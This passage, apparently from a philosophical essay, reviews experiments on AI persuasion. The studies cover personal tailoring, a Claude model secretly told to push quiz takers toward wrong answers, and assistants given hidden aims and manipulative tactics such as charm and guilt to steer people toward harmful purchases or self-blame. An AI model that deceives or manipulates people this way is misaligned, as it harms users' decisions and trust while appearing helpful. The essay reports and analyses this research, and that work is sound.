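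| What the researchers changed | Points added to the average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the individual, by any of the three methods | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Letting a second model choose the most promising reply, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same, for models that commercial developers had already refined | 0.63 |
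| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |

No method of tailoring added as much as one point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to use information added more than five times as much as tailoring did on average, and it beat seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. The amount of information explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. However, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

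These results count against the idea that a machine persuades better because it has a lot of information about its target. They count less clearly against the idea that prediction helps. In the third row of the table, the second model read the conversation so far and predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind. A seller needs this kind of conditional prediction, and for the open models it helped as much as the instruction to use information. But the replies the second model chose also contained more claims, so it may have learned mainly that information persuades nearly everyone, and little about what would persuade this participant.

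An untailored model also adapts to what a person types. If a participant says she opposes a new bus lane because her mother cannot walk far, the model can answer that objection without knowing her age or party. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds to a conversation and exclude any gain from adapting to the participant's messages.

The small effect fits the earlier calculation, in which a better guess about a customer helped little unless people differed in what persuaded them. On political questions, the appeals that persuade one person may mostly persuade others too. Purchases could be different, since one buyer may care only about running costs and another only about noise.

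A debate experiment once seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some of the human and machine opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

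When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with her opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in an ordinary debate between two humans. This means that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the facts, GPT-4 did not do reliably better than a human. Human debaters did not reliably gain from the facts either, though they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

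It is unclear whether tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original article reported that it did, based on a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this comparison. The corrected estimate was that the facts raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The much bigger experiments of 2025 are a better guide to the size of the effect.

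Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages were more influential when ChatGPT matched them to the reader's psychological profile. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), cites an experiment in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored using up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a well-written general message. The survey notes that a persuader who can tailor messages can always choose not to, so the useful question is how much the best tailoring adds.

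The debates also give reason to doubt that the volume of information alone explains a machine's persuasiveness. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it was still at least as persuasive as the humans, who wrote more.

### Persuaders with a reason to mislead

A quiz with right and wrong answers lets researchers see whether a persuader has informed or misled someone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for such a quiz. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for being right. Some answered alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had secret instructions to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders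 earned money when they succeeded.

| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers who followed a push towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers who followed a push towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Correct answers after a push towards the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Correct answers after a push towards the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Both human persuaders and Claude could therefore raise or lower people's scores, and Claude had the larger effect in both directions. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment only when it argued for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier studies had mixed results on whether machines or humans were more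 persuasive, and that differences in the studies' circumstances explained much of the variation.

One result looks more promising for the view that machines differ in kind. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of its lead with every question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive throughout. The decline was steepest when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that after quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. After the same experience with human partners, the rate hardly changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 per cent.

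The quiz takers may have been less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a human's, although they knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI. The researchers suggest other explanations. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the humans', used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and repeated the same rhetorical patterns. Earlier research has found that confident people lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, so an equally confident human might have lost credibility too. Claude's persuasiveness also fell only to about the level of the human persuaders, so the quiz takers seem to have stopped trusting it more than a person, rather than started trusting it less. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, preferably with half the quiz takers told whether their partner is a human or an AI.

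### Machines instructed to manipulate

Persuading somebody to support a policy is not necessarily manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the washing-machine sale. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about what to buy or how to handle an emotional problem. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help, a second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

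In the emotional decisions, 42.3 per cent of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the second version, compared with 12.8 per cent with the helpful version. The gap was also large in the financial decisions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 62.3 per cent against 35.8 in the abstract and 61.4 against 28.3 in the results section. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many choices shifted, so a hidden aim was enough to produce the effect without it.

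Most participants did not feel badly treated. In the financial decisions, 86.8 per cent of those who dealt with the second version found it helpful, and only 13.2 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The version with the list used mostly pleasant tactics such as charm, and used guilt in about 5 per cent of its replies to emotional problems. Human manipulators use these tactics too, as the father did when he made his daughter feel guilty about her trip.

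The experiment had no human manipulator for comparison, so it cannot show whether a human with the same hidden aim would have done as much damage. The choices were also imaginary, so the participants risked nothing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on tests that Google released with its Gemini 3 Pro model, gives people's decisions real stakes. It covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and separately measures how much a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Philosophers who disagree about whether manipulation lies in the method or the effect could each use the measure that fits their account.

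### Telling people that a machine wrote it

Labelling messages as AI-generated tests the kind view's prediction most directly, but the evidence so far gives that prediction little support. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in Hebrew in which a machine was as persuasive as human partners on controversial topics, even though people knew it was a machine.

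Two further results are consistent with this, though neither involved a label. When researchers slowed the models to human speed, participants found them more human and less persuasive, so seeming like a machine evidently did not stop the faster version from persuading people. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four. Those who thought they were facing an AI had 37.4 per cent higher odds of moving further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they were facing a human.

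That last figure is only a correlation. Participants may have decided that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good. Salvi and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to admit they lost when there is no human opponent to enjoy the win. If that is right, the source does matter, but in the machine's favour. Defenders of the kind view could welcome this, since it would mean that people treat arguing with a machine as a different sort of encounter.

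Labels appear to matter more in the economic games, where people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine. This may be because people rely on different things in the two kinds of experiment. A statistic about hospital waiting times is just as good whoever quotes it, so a reader who learns that it came from a machine has little reason to change her mind about hospitals. A player deciding whether to share money, however, wants to know how her partner will treat her. Labelling a list of facts is therefore an easier test of the degree view than labelling a promise, or the seller's "I'm so sorry about your floor."

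### Why a defender of the kind view can accept the figures

The scores in these experiments measure how far people's opinions moved, how much they gave and which answers they chose. They do not show whether anyone did wrong. Suppose a debater and a machine both quote a false figure about immigration and move their readers by ten points. If the debater knew the figure was false, he lied. Whether the machine lied depends on whether it can know or intend anything, which can't be determined from the change in readers' opinions.

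Most of the experiments also concealed whether the persuader was a human or a machine, which was a sensible way to compare the effects of what each writes. But participants who don't know whether the persuader is a person cannot decide whether to resent them, and have no chance to demand an explanation after the conversation ends. The design therefore leaves out the relationship that Strawson and Darwall describe.

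The figures rule out one strong version of the kind view, that a persuader needs real understanding or feeling to move people. The canvassers may well have cared about Save the Children, but the machine raised about three times as much, and participants rated it as more empathetic. If human understanding matters, it did not give these canvassers an advantage over text when persuading strangers.

It might do so between people who know each other. All the human persuaders in these comparisons were strangers to their targets, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends, or from doctors to their patients, can be unusually effective. If the woman's sister told her not to bother with the leak sensor, she might take that advice over a machine's 37 well-chosen facts. Her reason may be that her sister knows her kitchen, which a machine could learn about too, or that her sister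 will visit on Sunday and have to answer for the advice if the floor floods again.
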